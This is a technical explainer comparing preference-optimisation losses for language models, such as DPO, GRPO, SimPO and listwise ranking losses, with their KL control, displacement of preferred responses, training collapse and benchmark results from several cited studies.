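GRPO's penalty also does little to keep a response's probability low when the reference policy gives it a low probability. With two possible answers and groups of two, the better answer ends up with a probability of at least 1 − β for any nonzero reference probability. For example, if a correct answer has a reference probability of one in a million, the reward gap is 1 and β = 0.1, the optimum from which DPO is derived gives the answer a probability of 2%, while the policy GRPO settles at gives it 90%. GRPO would have to sample the answer before it could learn from it, however.

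Two changes to GRPO recover the usual optimum. The first is to multiply D by π_θ/π_old, where π_old is the policy that generated the responses, so that the gradient also reflects how often the policy produces each response. The second is to stop dividing the advantages by the standard deviation. With only the first change, the optimum regains its exponential form, but with the advantage in place of the reward.

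### What DPO leaves unchecked

The KL divergence is an average over responses that the policy would generate. The DPO loss depends only on score differences between responses in the dataset, which may be quite different from those the policy would generate. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that if a response is not in the dataset, its probability under the policy has no effect on the loss.

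Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The dataset contains only A, which the judge preferred, and B, which it rejected. The table compares two policies that DPO might reach with β = 0.1.

| | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.693 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 89.1% | 8.9% | 2% | 0.585 | 0.38 |
| Policy 2 | 1% | 0.1% | 98.9% | 0.585 | 3.81 |

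Both policies make A ten times as probable as B, so they have the same loss. However, Policy 2 almost always answers with C, which nobody has judged, and its KL divergence is ten times as large as Policy 1's. Favouring C would be welcome if C were better than A and disastrous if C were gibberish, but the loss is the same in either case.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) formalise this weakness in *The Importance of Online Data*. They prove that DPO is guaranteed to approach the best policy only under global coverage, which means that no policy under consideration gives any response more than a fixed multiple of its reference probability. Online RLHF needs this only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference, because its KL penalty keeps the policy within that limit. They also prove that, when coverage is partial, a policy trained with DPO can have an infinite KL divergence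 from its reference. Real language models give every string some probability, so the divergence stays finite, but it can be very large. If the reference probability of C were one in a billion, Policy 2's KL divergence would be about 20.

Their remedy, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated on fresh responses from the policy. These responses need no labels, so HyPO doesn't require a reward model. In summarising Reddit posts, HyPO beat DPO as judged by GPT-4 and stayed closer to the reference policy. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses unlabelled responses in the same way to control the KL divergence of another preference method, ComPO.

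Even an explicit penalty gives limited protection against rare failures. A response that has become a billion times as probable as under the reference adds only 0.02 to the KL divergence if the policy produces it 0.1% of the time.

### When DPO and reward maximisation coincide

DPO's derivation promises the same optimum as maximising reward minus a KL penalty. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that this holds only if every pair in the data satisfies

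log[π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] > −[r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)]/β.

The reference policy may give the rejected response a higher probability, as long as the reward gap is large enough to compensate. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0, the reference policy makes the worse response four times as likely as the better one, so the left side is −1.39. With β = 1, the right side is −1, so the condition fails and the worse response is still more likely under the optimal policy. With β = 0.25, the right side is −4 and the condition holds.

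The inequality correctly identifies the pairs on which the optimal policy contradicts the judge, but it doesn't separate DPO from reward maximisation. Suppose judges follow the Bradley–Terry model and compare the two responses many times. They choose the better one 73% of the time, so the DPO loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by 1. With β = 1, the policy with that gap gives the better response a probability of 40%. That policy is also the reward-maximising one, although the condition fails. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF also ends up favouring the rejected response in such cases, but they consider this the right trade-off for RLHF and a failure for DPO.

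Their argument is more useful as a warning about how to read the loss. DPO's loss falls as soon as the policy favours the preferred response more than the reference did, even if the policy still favours the rejected one. The pair's weight in the gradient also shrinks as the policy closes that gap. If the reference makes the rejected response e²⁰ times as probable as the preferred one and β = 0.1, the weight drops from 0.50 at the start to 0.12 by the time the two responses are equally probable. Yang and colleagues propose Constrained Preference Optimization, which adds constraints that push the preferred response's probability above the rejected one's.

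It is debatable whether a policy should always satisfy such constraints. Every additional token lowers a response's probability, so a careful 300-token answer is normally far less probable than a careless 20-token one, even for a model that usually answers carefully.

### What a list changes

A ranking constrains more responses relative to the reference policy than a pair does. If the judge in the three-response example had ranked A above B above C, the Plackett–Luce loss would start at log 6, or 1.79. Policy 2 would have a higher loss, 2.70, so training would move away from it.

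A fourth response outside the list could still take the probability that C took before, because the scores in a longer list can still all shift together. Even 16 responses are a tiny fraction of what a language model can write. Sampling new lists from the current policy helps more, because a response that becomes common will soon appear in a list, where the judge can rank it last. The reverse-KL version of f-RPO also discourages the scores from all falling together.

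Ranking the implicit rewards correctly doesn't guarantee that the policy's own probabilities follow the ranking. A response can gain more than its neighbour and still be less probable if it started far behind. Haldar and colleagues give a condition on β that rules this out. For two neighbouring responses in a ranking, let Δ be the gap between their implicit rewards at the optimum, and let b be the log of how many times more probable the lower-ranked one is under the reference policy. The trained policy's probabilities follow the ranking if

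β ≤ Δ/b for every neighbouring pair in which b is positive.

If the reference policy already agrees with the ranking, any β works. For two responses, with Δ equal to the reward gap, this is essentially a rearrangement of Yang and colleagues' inequality.

Suppose the implicit rewards of four ranked responses are 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 and 0, and the reference policy makes the third response 20 times as probable as the second. Then b = log 20 ≈ 3.0, and β can be at most 0.17. If the reference instead made the worst response 20 times as probable as the best, and only those two mattered, β could be as high as 0.5. A full ranking requires a smaller β because the gaps between neighbours are smaller than the gap between the extremes. The theorem also requires one β to work for every prompt, so the neighbouring pair that needs the smallest β sets the limit for the whole dataset. Lowering β makes the policy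 move further from its reference for the same gap in implicit reward.

### Measured effects of β

Leng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with four values of β, using either one random pair or eight good and eight bad responses per prompt. All runs included an NLL term on the good responses. The table shows average scores on 15 benchmarks, using the better of two checkpoints where both were tested.

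| Loss | β = 2 | β = 5 | β = 10 | β = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 48.5 | 46.5 | 44.3 | 43.3 |
| Margin | 49.8 | 50.4 | 50.8 | 51.2 |
| MPO | 51.2 | 51.7 | 46.5 | 44.9 |
| All-pairs | 52.0 | 50.7 | 47.6 | 45.6 |
| Softmax | 50.9 | 48.2 | 45.3 | 43.8 |

These losses average the log-ratio over tokens, so for a 500-token response, β = 2 corresponds to β = 0.004 in the usual DPO loss. Even the largest value here is therefore small by ordinary standards.

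For most of the losses, a large β removed much of the benefit of preference training. A larger β makes the loss flatten after a smaller change in the policy, so the model learns less from the contrast between good and bad responses. At β = 15, DPO and softmax scored little better than imitating the good responses alone, which scored 42.7. The margin loss, however, improved with every increase in β.

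The choice of β can reverse a comparison between losses. At β = 15, margin was 5.6 points ahead of all-pairs, but at β = 2 it was 2.2 points behind. The best values of β also differed on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, where margin did best at β = 2 and MPO at β = 15. Scores on that model varied much less, from 29.6 to 32.8 across all five losses. The sweeps measured benchmark scores, not KL divergence, so they don't show how far each policy moved from the reference.

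Tang and Feng also varied β, but only for their Mallows-RMJ loss on top-two rankings, so their sweep can't show whether rankings need a different β from pairs.

When each pair appears once in a fixed dataset, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' scores grows, whatever the value of β. How far the policy moves from the reference therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of training steps as well as β.

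### Training without a reference policy

SimPO, the variant of DPO without a reference policy, has the loss

L_SimPO = −E[log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ )],

where |y| is the number of tokens in y and γ is the fixed margin. DPO's reference policy in effect gives each pair its own threshold, because the preferred response has to beat the rejected one by more than it did under the reference. SimPO sets the same threshold for every pair. Once SimPO has fitted a pair, the policy itself favours the preferred response, at least per token, which DPO does not guarantee.

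*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) derives the core of this loss in the same way as DPO's, but replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability. The best policy is then proportional to exp(r/α), where α is the weight of the bonus, and the partition function cancels as before. Length normalisation and the margin are practical additions that do not follow from the derivation. An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a reference that gives every response the same probability. Fluent text is no more probable than random tokens under such a reference, so only the reward and the starting point of training favour it.

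In offline training, SimPO can still do as well as DPO. Tang and Feng compared the two on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where a language model judges answers against those of an older GPT-4 model. The table shows win rates, DPO first and SimPO second. The length-controlled rate corrects for judges' preference for long answers.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
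|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% → 44.2% | 40.2% → 38.8% | 32.6% → 33.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.0% → 54.1% | 56.1% → 47.2% | 59.9% → 57.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.3% → 26.3% | 19.9% → 30.1% | 16.8% → 19.3% |

SimPO did better throughout on Mistral and worse throughout on Gemma. On new prompts from UltraFeedback, the Llama model beat the dataset's preferred responses 62.4% of the time after DPO and 50.2% after SimPO.

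Online training without a reference was much less reliable. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using RLOO with either a KL penalty or a length-normalised entropy bonus. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the KL penalty kept training stable, but no strength of entropy bonus prevented over-optimisation, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward model instead of writing better summaries. Lowering the learning rate to 10⁻⁷ stabilised the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter models, but the smaller one did about as well without the entropy bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat its starting point, even at half that rate. Each setting was run only once, so this odd result may be due to chance.

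Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO works offline because the fixed dataset and the margin partly replace the reference policy. However, a fixed dataset is not always enough, since most models in the *ECHO* experiments collapsed when trained on ranked lists without a reference policy.

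## Training stability

Training can be unstable in four ways. A run may collapse, with a model that had been improving starting to write repetitive or meaningless text. Repeating a run with a different random seed, which changes details such as data order, may give a different result. Small changes in β, the learning rate or the length of training may have large effects. The preferred responses may become less probable while the loss falls. These problems need not occur together, and a model can still write well after its preferred responses have become less probable.

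### How preferred responses lose probability

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the last problem likelihood displacement. It occurs when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, but that doesn't explain why the log-probability falls.

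Suppose each response is a single token, and training prefers "No" to "Never".

1. The model turns the prompt into a vector, called the hidden state. Each token in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, and the dot product of the two is the token's logit. A softmax over the logits gives the probabilities.
2. The fastest way to widen the gap between "No" and "Never" is to move the hidden state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector.
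3. "No" and "Never" have similar meanings, so most of what they share cancels in the subtraction. What remains may point away from negative answers altogether.
4. Every token whose vector lies in that direction gains, whether or not it appears in the data.

The first coordinate of each vector in the table stands for agreement and the second for plainness. Training has moved the hidden state by (1, 1), the difference between "No" and "Never".

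| Token | Vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (−1, 1) | 0 | 60% | 29% |
| Never (rejected) | (−2, 0) | −2 | 20% | 1% |
| Yes | (1, 1) | +2 | 20% | 70% |

Before DPO training, the model was three times as likely to answer "No", the preferred response, as "Never". After training, it is 22 times as likely, which lowers the DPO loss from 0.693 to 0.598 with β = 0.1, even though the model now usually answers "Yes".

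Razin and colleagues observed this in real models trained with DPO on one prompt at a time. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No", averaged over ten prompts, fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and much of the lost probability went to forms of "Yes". Sometimes the change was harmless, as when Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No" and nearly all the probability of "Yes" moved to variants such as lowercase "yes".

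The same thing can happen with full responses. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. The model refused 74.4% of the training prompts before DPO and 33.4% afterwards.

Their theory predicts that displacement is worse when the model's hidden states for the two responses are similar. They measure this similarity by adding up the hidden states over each response and comparing the totals. On subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, training on the most similar pairs caused the largest falls in the preferred responses' probability, while training on the least similar pairs raised it. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that preferred responses also lose probability in test data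 the model never trained on.

### Why more rejected responses can make it worse

A rejected response also causes trouble by itself. Lowering a token's probability raises every other token's logit in proportion to that other token's current probability. Suppose the most likely next token has a probability of 70%, a sensible alternative has 10%, and a rejected token has 1%, while many rare tokens share the rest. One large step against the rejected token raises the most likely token to 82% and cuts the alternative to 6%. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect.

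With one-token responses, DPO's upward push on the preferred token cancels this side effect. Longer responses soon diverge, after which the tokens of the rejected response receive only the downward push. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, finds the effect when the rejected response is an "easy negative". DPO's weighting is then often too weak to suppress a large and noisy gradient from that response. In *Rethinking DPO* (2025), Cho, Oh and colleagues also blame the dominant influence of rejected responses and propose a loss that limits it.

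Adding rejected responses to a group does not necessarily increase the total downward push, because the coefficients of most group losses still sum to zero. But it can make training less stable in three other ways.

Some losses keep updating the model strongly until the preferred response has a larger lead in implicit reward. DPO's weight on a pair falls to about 5% at a lead of 3, but a softmax loss with eight equally scored rejected responses doesn't reach that weight until the lead is about 5.

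Second, updates for different responses interfere with each other. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tested this with 64 prompts. Training on one pair raised the probability of the preferred response and of others with a similar meaning, and hardly affected unrelated ones. When many pairs were trained together, the gradient from each pair affected related responses in other pairs, which the paper suggests as a cause of displacement. Razin and colleagues prove that adding training examples can increase displacement even when the preferences in those examples don't contradict each other.

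Third, training on groups may move the policy faster. At the start of training, the all-pairs loss has the same average gradient as DPO on a random pair from the group, but with less noise. Optimisers such as Adam take larger steps when successive gradients point in similar directions, so the same number of updates can move the policy further, including in a harmful direction. This would explain the next results well, though nobody has tested it on them.

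### Training with and without an NLL term

A contrastive loss doesn't change if all responses lose the same amount of log-probability. The usual remedy is to add a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term, which rises when the preferred responses become less likely. The gradient of this term also doesn't fade once the policy has separated good responses from bad.

Leng and colleagues trained two models for 1,139 steps at β = 2, with and without an NLL term of weight 1 on the good responses. As in their comparison of β values, DPO used one random pair per prompt and the group losses used 16 responses. The table shows the average benchmark scores at the end of training. Before this training, Gemma scored 27.9 and Olmo scored 39.0.

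| Loss | Gemma-3-4B, no NLL | Gemma-3-4B, NLL | Olmo 3 7B, no NLL | Olmo 3 7B, NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 24.1 | 31.3 | 45.6 | 48.3 |
| All-pairs | 17.5 | 30.2 | 11.3 | 52.0 |
| Softmax | 16.4 | 28.9 | 8.8 | 50.0 |
| MPO | 15.6 | 30.3 | 4.5 | 51.2 |
| Margin | 8.6 | 29.7 | 2.1 | 47.8 |

Without the NLL term, every group loss did worse than DPO on both models. On Olmo, DPO still improved the starting model, while all four group losses severely degraded it. The model trained with the margin loss scored zero on every mathematics, reasoning and coding test.

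The averages understate the damage. The Gemma model trained with the all-pairs loss fell from 35.6 to 16.8 on the MATH500 problems, but rose from 20.4 to 28.6 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. Broken text can probably satisfy some formatting instructions by accident, which may explain the IFBench gain.

Training collapsed even with the all-pairs loss, which is only an average of ordinary DPO losses, so a softmax or other formula that couples the responses cannot be the sole cause.

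Models trained with the group losses also improved quickly before they failed. On Olmo without the NLL term, softmax had reached 46.1 and all-pairs 45.7 by step 300, about what DPO scored at step 1,100, so stopping early would have avoided the failure.

The NLL term prevented outright collapse, but the group losses were still not always as steady as DPO. With the term and β = 5, softmax on Gemma fell from 32.8 at step 200 to 28.2 at the end. At β = 2, none of the group losses on Gemma finished more than half a point above training on the good responses alone, which gave 29.8. On Olmo, training on the good responses alone gave 42.5, and contrasting them with bad responses clearly improved on that.

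The pattern is weaker in online training. Leng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 100 steps on mathematics problems, with eight new responses per problem. Without the NLL term, the group losses scored between 44.1 and 46.6 on six mathematics tests, and DPO scored 43.5. Adding the term raised the group losses to between 46.6 and 47.6, and DPO to 45.7. These scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't reflect any later collapse. The training curves show that several runs without the term collapsed after early gains. The new samples may also have helped, as they do in keeping a policy near its reference.

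These results all come from single runs, with no measure of chance variation. Leng and colleagues tested offline training without the NLL term only at β = 2, the smallest value they used, and all their reported 32-billion-parameter results include the term.

Filtering the training pairs can work better than adding an NLL term. In the refusal experiment, the NLL term prevented the drop in refusals, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses raised refusals more.

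Another approach is to build absolute probabilities into the loss. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, introduced both InfoNCA, the softmax loss with target probabilities, and an alternative called NCA. NCA scores each response separately:

L_NCA = −Σ [w_i log σ(s_i) + (1/K) log σ(−s_i)],

where w_i is the response's target share, computed from its rating. The first term raises the score and the second lowers it. They balance at s_i = log(K w_i), so a response with more than an average share should end up more probable than under the reference policy. With four responses and a target share of 70% for the best one, its ideal score is log 2.8 ≈ 1.0.

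InfoNCA with four responses lowered the probability of preferred responses, as DPO did, while NCA raised it. This drop, called displacement, mattered most for reasoning. On pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, DPO lowered a Mixtral 8×7B model's average from 56.3 to 50.1, while NCA raised it to 57.9. In chat, InfoNCA did at least as well as NCA, so the drop seems to have been harmless there. Chen, He and colleagues also found that NCA was less sensitive to its settings and that DPO sometimes collapsed. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty in DPO's derivation to find other losses that avoid displacement.

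### How far a loss keeps pushing

Li and colleagues traced the collapse of their *ECHO* driving models, described earlier, to a shift in the hidden state. Preference training moved the hidden state by nearly the same vector at every position, for every prompt, and for both preferred and rejected responses. In four collapsed models, this shift alone lowered the log-probability of both kinds of response by 15 to 65 per token but changed the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7, so the ranking loss did little to stop it.

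The shift also favours some tokens, and once it is large enough, one token outscores whichever token the model would otherwise have chosen. Adding the shift to an untrained model reproduced the collapse, while adding random vectors of the same length did not. Removing half of the shift's effect from a collapsed Llama-2 model's logits cut the share of degenerate texts from 100% to zero.

Li and colleagues explain the differences between losses by how far apart the preferred and rejected responses must be, in log-probability per token, before each loss's gradient is nearly zero. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback pairs, with the usual training budget and with three times that budget.

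| Loss | Gap demanded | Degenerate texts, usual budget | Degenerate texts, triple budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking with a reference policy | 42 | 99% | 99% |
| SimPO | 2.4 | 0.7% | 28% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.3 | 3% | 1% |

These runs used pairs, so collapse can occur without lists. It can also occur with a reference policy. DPO is less prone to collapse because it sums log-probabilities over a whole response, so a small change in each of several hundred tokens is enough to make its loss small.

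By the same measure, the length-normalised losses of Leng and colleagues require a gap of about 2.5 at β = 2, close to SimPO's and roughly eight times ordinary DPO's. Their runs without the NLL term were therefore a harsh test for both pairs and groups.

The *ECHO* experiments also show a limit of the NLL term. When a Llama-2 model was trained on lists with this term for three times the usual budget, only 2% of its texts were degenerate. But when the model read rejected responses, 71% of the probability that training had taken from other tokens still went to a single rare token. Penalising the shift directly removed this concentration, but 6% to 12% of texts were then degenerate, so reducing one problem does not always reduce the other.

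Developers cannot rely on ranking accuracy to detect these problems. Across 17 Llama-2 runs, models that ranked unseen responses more accurately tended to write texts that a reward model scored lower (rank correlation −0.78).

### Are groups more stable than pairs?

*LIRE* (2024) gives some evidence that training on groups of responses is more stable. It reports that a base Llama2-7B model trained on pairs sometimes collapsed into repeated, meaningless words, and it reports no such collapse with several responses per prompt. But a fine-tuned version of Llama did not collapse on pairs either, so the starting model also mattered. The LIRE loss also weights each response's gradient by its reward, which the paper compares to a built-in imitation term, so the benefit may come from the loss rather than from using groups.

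Leng and colleagues' results suggest that group losses are less stable than DPO, at least without an NLL term. Even with one, three of their four group losses varied more across values of β than DPO did on Olmo, and only the margin loss varied less.

Haldar and colleagues tested random variation directly by training each model with five seeds. They used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well each model's scores matched the correct ranking of five responses. The table shows the standard error of the average correlation, where smaller values mean the seeds agreed more closely.

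| Loss | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs | 0.0014 | 0.0041 | 0.0005 |
| Plackett–Luce | 0.0017 | 0.0045 | 0.0006 |
| f-RPO, total variation | 0.0017 | 0.0035 | 0.0005 |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 0.0039 | 0.0068 | 0.0008 |
| Mallows-RMJ | – | 0.0111 | 0.0023 |

Plackett–Luce was no steadier than DPO, and results from two of the other ranking losses varied more. The comparison is reasonably fair because each update used either 160 pairs or 16 rankings of five responses, which also contain 160 pairs. But five seeds give only a rough estimate of spread, so the small differences between DPO and Plackett–Luce mean little.

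These runs cannot show whether rankings prevent collapse. Ranking correlation can stay high while a model's writing deteriorates. The runs were also short. With 1,675 training prompts, each ranked run lasted only about 105 updates, and on Olmo the group losses without an NLL term were still performing well after 200 updates.

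## Quality of the trained model: pairs against groups

Anyone who has scored 16 responses to a prompt can train DPO on a random good response and a random bad one, or on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The second option, the best–worst pair, needs no extra labels. Many academic studies already use it, so it is the baseline a group method has to beat.

### A well-chosen pair against sixteen responses

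Leng and colleagues compared both kinds of pair with their four group losses. They started from fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3.1 32B. The prompts came from Olmo 3's preference data, and 16 models generated the responses, ranging from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 to the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss. A reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family scored the responses. Each group had 16 responses, half good and half bad, except that the groups for Olmo 3.1 32B had eight.

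Every run made one pass over the prompts, and every loss included the NLL term. The scores below are averages over 15 tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and instruction-following. Gemma's average covers only 13 of them because it was too weak for the two sets of AIME competition problems.

| Training | Gemma 3 4B | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 39.0 | 47.3 |
| Imitating the good responses | 29.8 | 42.7 | 52.2 |
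| DPO, random pair | 32.8 | 48.5 | 56.5 |
| DPO, best–worst pair | 31.7 | 50.5 | 58.4 |
| Margin | 32.0 | 51.2 | 57.5 |
| MPO | 32.3 | 51.7 | 58.8 |
| Softmax | 32.8 | 50.9 | 58.4 |
| All-pairs | 31.8 | 52.0 | 59.6 |

On the two Olmo models, the all-pairs loss did best, beating DPO on random pairs by 3.5 and 3.1 points. Switching DPO from random to best–worst pairs gave 2.0 and 1.9 of those points, about 60% of the gain. On the 32-billion-parameter model, best–worst DPO matched the softmax loss and beat the margin loss. On Gemma, no group loss beat DPO on random pairs, and DPO did slightly worse with best–worst pairs than with random ones.

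The Gemma comparison was uneven, however, because DPO on random pairs reached 32.8 with β = 10, but Leng and colleagues ran best–worst DPO only with β = 2. At that value, random pairs scored 31.8, best–worst pairs 31.7, and the group losses between 29.6 and 32.0. So the choice of pair made no real difference on Gemma, and most of the group losses did worse than both kinds of pair. The restriction matters less for the Olmo models, because β = 2 was the best value for random pairs on the smaller model and every method used it on the larger one.

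Separating mathematics from the other subjects shows where groups still have an advantage.

| Training | Olmo 7B, mathematics | Olmo 7B, other tests | Olmo 32B, mathematics | Olmo 32B, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pair | 46.5 | 49.8 | 52.8 | 59.0 |
| DPO, best–worst pair | 51.1 | 50.2 | 59.4 | 57.7 |
| All-pairs | 52.2 | 51.8 | 59.6 | 59.5 |

On mathematics tests, training on the best–worst pair gave 81% of the all-pairs gain for the smaller model and 97% for the larger. On the other tests, it gave a fifth of the all-pairs gain for the smaller model and did worse than a random pair for the larger. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that the reward model is most likely to have overestimated the response it scored highest out of 16, and that training on all the good responses dilutes such mistakes.

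On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 30.0 before preference training and between 12.1 and 21.5 after it, whether Leng and colleagues used a loss that compares pairs or one that ranks groups.

Comparing the best group loss with a single DPO run also biases the result towards groups. On the smaller Olmo model, the best group result is the highest from 16 combinations of loss and β, while random-pair DPO was tried with four settings and best–worst DPO with one. For each run, Leng and colleagues also reported the better of two checkpoints. Each setting was run once, so we don't know how much scores vary by chance.

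A stricter comparison fixes β at 2 and evaluates every model at the end of training. All-pairs is still the best loss on both Olmo models, scoring 52.0 against 50.2 for best–worst DPO on the smaller model and 58.9 against 58.1 on the larger one. On the smaller model, MPO (51.2) also scores higher than best–worst DPO, while softmax (50.0) and margin (47.8) score lower. On the larger model, the lowest score among the four group losses is 56.8.

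### How large a group needs to be

Leng and colleagues also varied the group size on the smaller Olmo model. They count all the responses in a group in their main text but only one side in their appendix, so "group size 8" in the appendix means 16 responses. The table counts all responses. With two responses, every group loss is the same as DPO, so the first column shows random-pair DPO at the β used for each loss.

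| Loss | 2 responses | 4 responses | 8 responses | 16 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-pairs, β = 2 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 51.7 | 52.0 |
| Softmax, β = 2 | 48.5 | 50.9 | 51.8 | 50.9 |
| MPO, β = 5 | 46.5 | 49.4 | 50.9 | 51.7 |
| Margin, β = 15 | 43.3 | 45.4 | 49.8 | 51.2 |

For the all-pairs loss, going from two responses to four added 2.1 of the 3.5 points, about as much as switching from a random pair to the best–worst pair. Going from eight to 16 added only 0.3 points. The softmax loss did worse with 16 responses than with eight.

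The margin loss appears to benefit most from larger groups, but one benchmark exaggerates its improvement. Its score on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, rose from about 50 to 72 when the group grew from four responses to eight, which alone adds 1.4 points to the average. BBH scores also jump by about 20 points elsewhere, such as when β changes from 2 to 5 in random-pair DPO, while scores on similar reasoning tests hardly move. A change in how the model formats its answers could explain this better than a change in its reasoning ability.

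In online training on mathematics problems, the group losses beat DPO by 0.9 to 1.9 points when all included the NLL term. Much of this lead came from one set of competition problems, AMC 2023, where they were ahead by 4.2 to 6.9 points. Their lead averaged between zero and 1.5 points across the other five tests, and DPO beat three of the four group losses on MATH500. This comparison has no best–worst baseline because answers were only marked right or wrong, so every correct–incorrect pair is equally extreme.

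### Changing the loss and lengthening the list

A listwise method often changes both the amount of data per prompt and the model of how judges choose. Tang and Feng tested enough combinations to separate the two effects. For each of about 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts, they used five ranked responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their DPO baseline uses the best–worst pair, which makes it the stronger of the two baselines above.

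GPT-4.1-mini judged the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, on Arena-Hard and against the preferred responses to 1,961 held-out UltraFeedback prompts. The table shows win rates in percent.

| Loss | Data from each ranking | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Best and worst | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 | 62.4 |
| DPO, all pairs | Top two, split into pairs | 33.0 | 38.5 | 29.6 | 52.0 |
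| Plackett–Luce | Best of five | 41.3 | 48.1 | 35.6 | 64.6 |
| Plackett–Luce | Top two in order | 40.1 | 47.7 | 35.8 | 64.0 |
| Mallows-RMJ | Best and worst | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 | 66.3 |
| Mallows-RMJ | Best of five | 39.2 | 51.2 | 36.3 | 67.6 |
| Mallows-RMJ | Top two in order | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 | 68.9 |

The standard errors are about 1.7 points for the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate, 0.3 for the length-controlled one and 1.0 for UltraFeedback. The 95% intervals on Arena-Hard extend about two points either way. These figures include uncertainty from the choice of test prompts but not variation between training runs.

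Mallows-RMJ with the top two responses beat DPO by 12.8 points on the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate. Mallows-RMJ trained on the same pairs as DPO beat it by 8.5 points, so two thirds of the gain came from changing the loss and the rest from using lists instead of pairs. Changing the loss accounted for 60% of the gain on UltraFeedback and 85% on Arena-Hard.

Plackett–Luce reduces to DPO for two responses, so the whole difference between them must come from using a list instead of a pair. Comparing the best response with the other four, instead of with only the worst, raised the ordinary win rate by 7.8 points. Adding the order of the top two responses gave no further improvement.

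The poor result for all-pairs DPO seems to contradict Leng and colleagues, who got their best scores from an all-pairs loss, but the two methods train differently. Naming the top two of five responses gives seven pairs, which Tang and Feng added to the dataset as separate examples. Training took 11.5 hours, compared with 1.5 for ordinary DPO, so the model probably received about seven times as many updates and trained on the top responses repeatedly. Repetition of this kind made the InstructGPT reward model overfit. Leng and colleagues instead average the pairs from one prompt within a single update. The number of updates alone could explain the conflicting results.

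### Longer answers and a different judge

Correcting for length hardly changes DPO's AlpacaEval win rate, which rises from 40.2% to 41.2%. The correction lowers the win rate by 11 points for Mallows-RMJ with the top two responses and by 7.6 points for Plackett–Luce with the top two. This suggests that models trained with these two losses write longer answers and that the judge scores longer answers higher.

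Controlling for length removes nearly all of the advantage over DPO. The 12.8-point lead of Mallows-RMJ falls to 0.7, and Plackett–Luce with the top two falls 1.1 points behind DPO. Some of the extra length may add useful information, so the control can remove real improvements along with padding. But win rates without this control are, on their own, weak evidence of better answers.

DPO and the pairwise version of Mallows-RMJ used the same best–worst pairs, but the gap between the two win rates was −1 point for DPO and +9 points for Mallows-RMJ. This difference must come from the loss or its settings, so the labels cannot be the only cause of the extra length.

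Results on two other models were mixed. The table compares DPO with Mallows-RMJ on the top two responses, with DPO first.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.0% → 55.6% | 56.1% → 59.8% | 59.9% → 60.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.3% → 29.6% | 19.9% → 37.6% | 16.8% → 16.9% |

Only Mistral shows a clear gain after controlling for length, and that gain does not appear on Arena-Hard. Tang and Feng did not report the pairwise version of Mallows-RMJ for these models, so there is no way to tell whether the list or the loss produced Mistral's gain.

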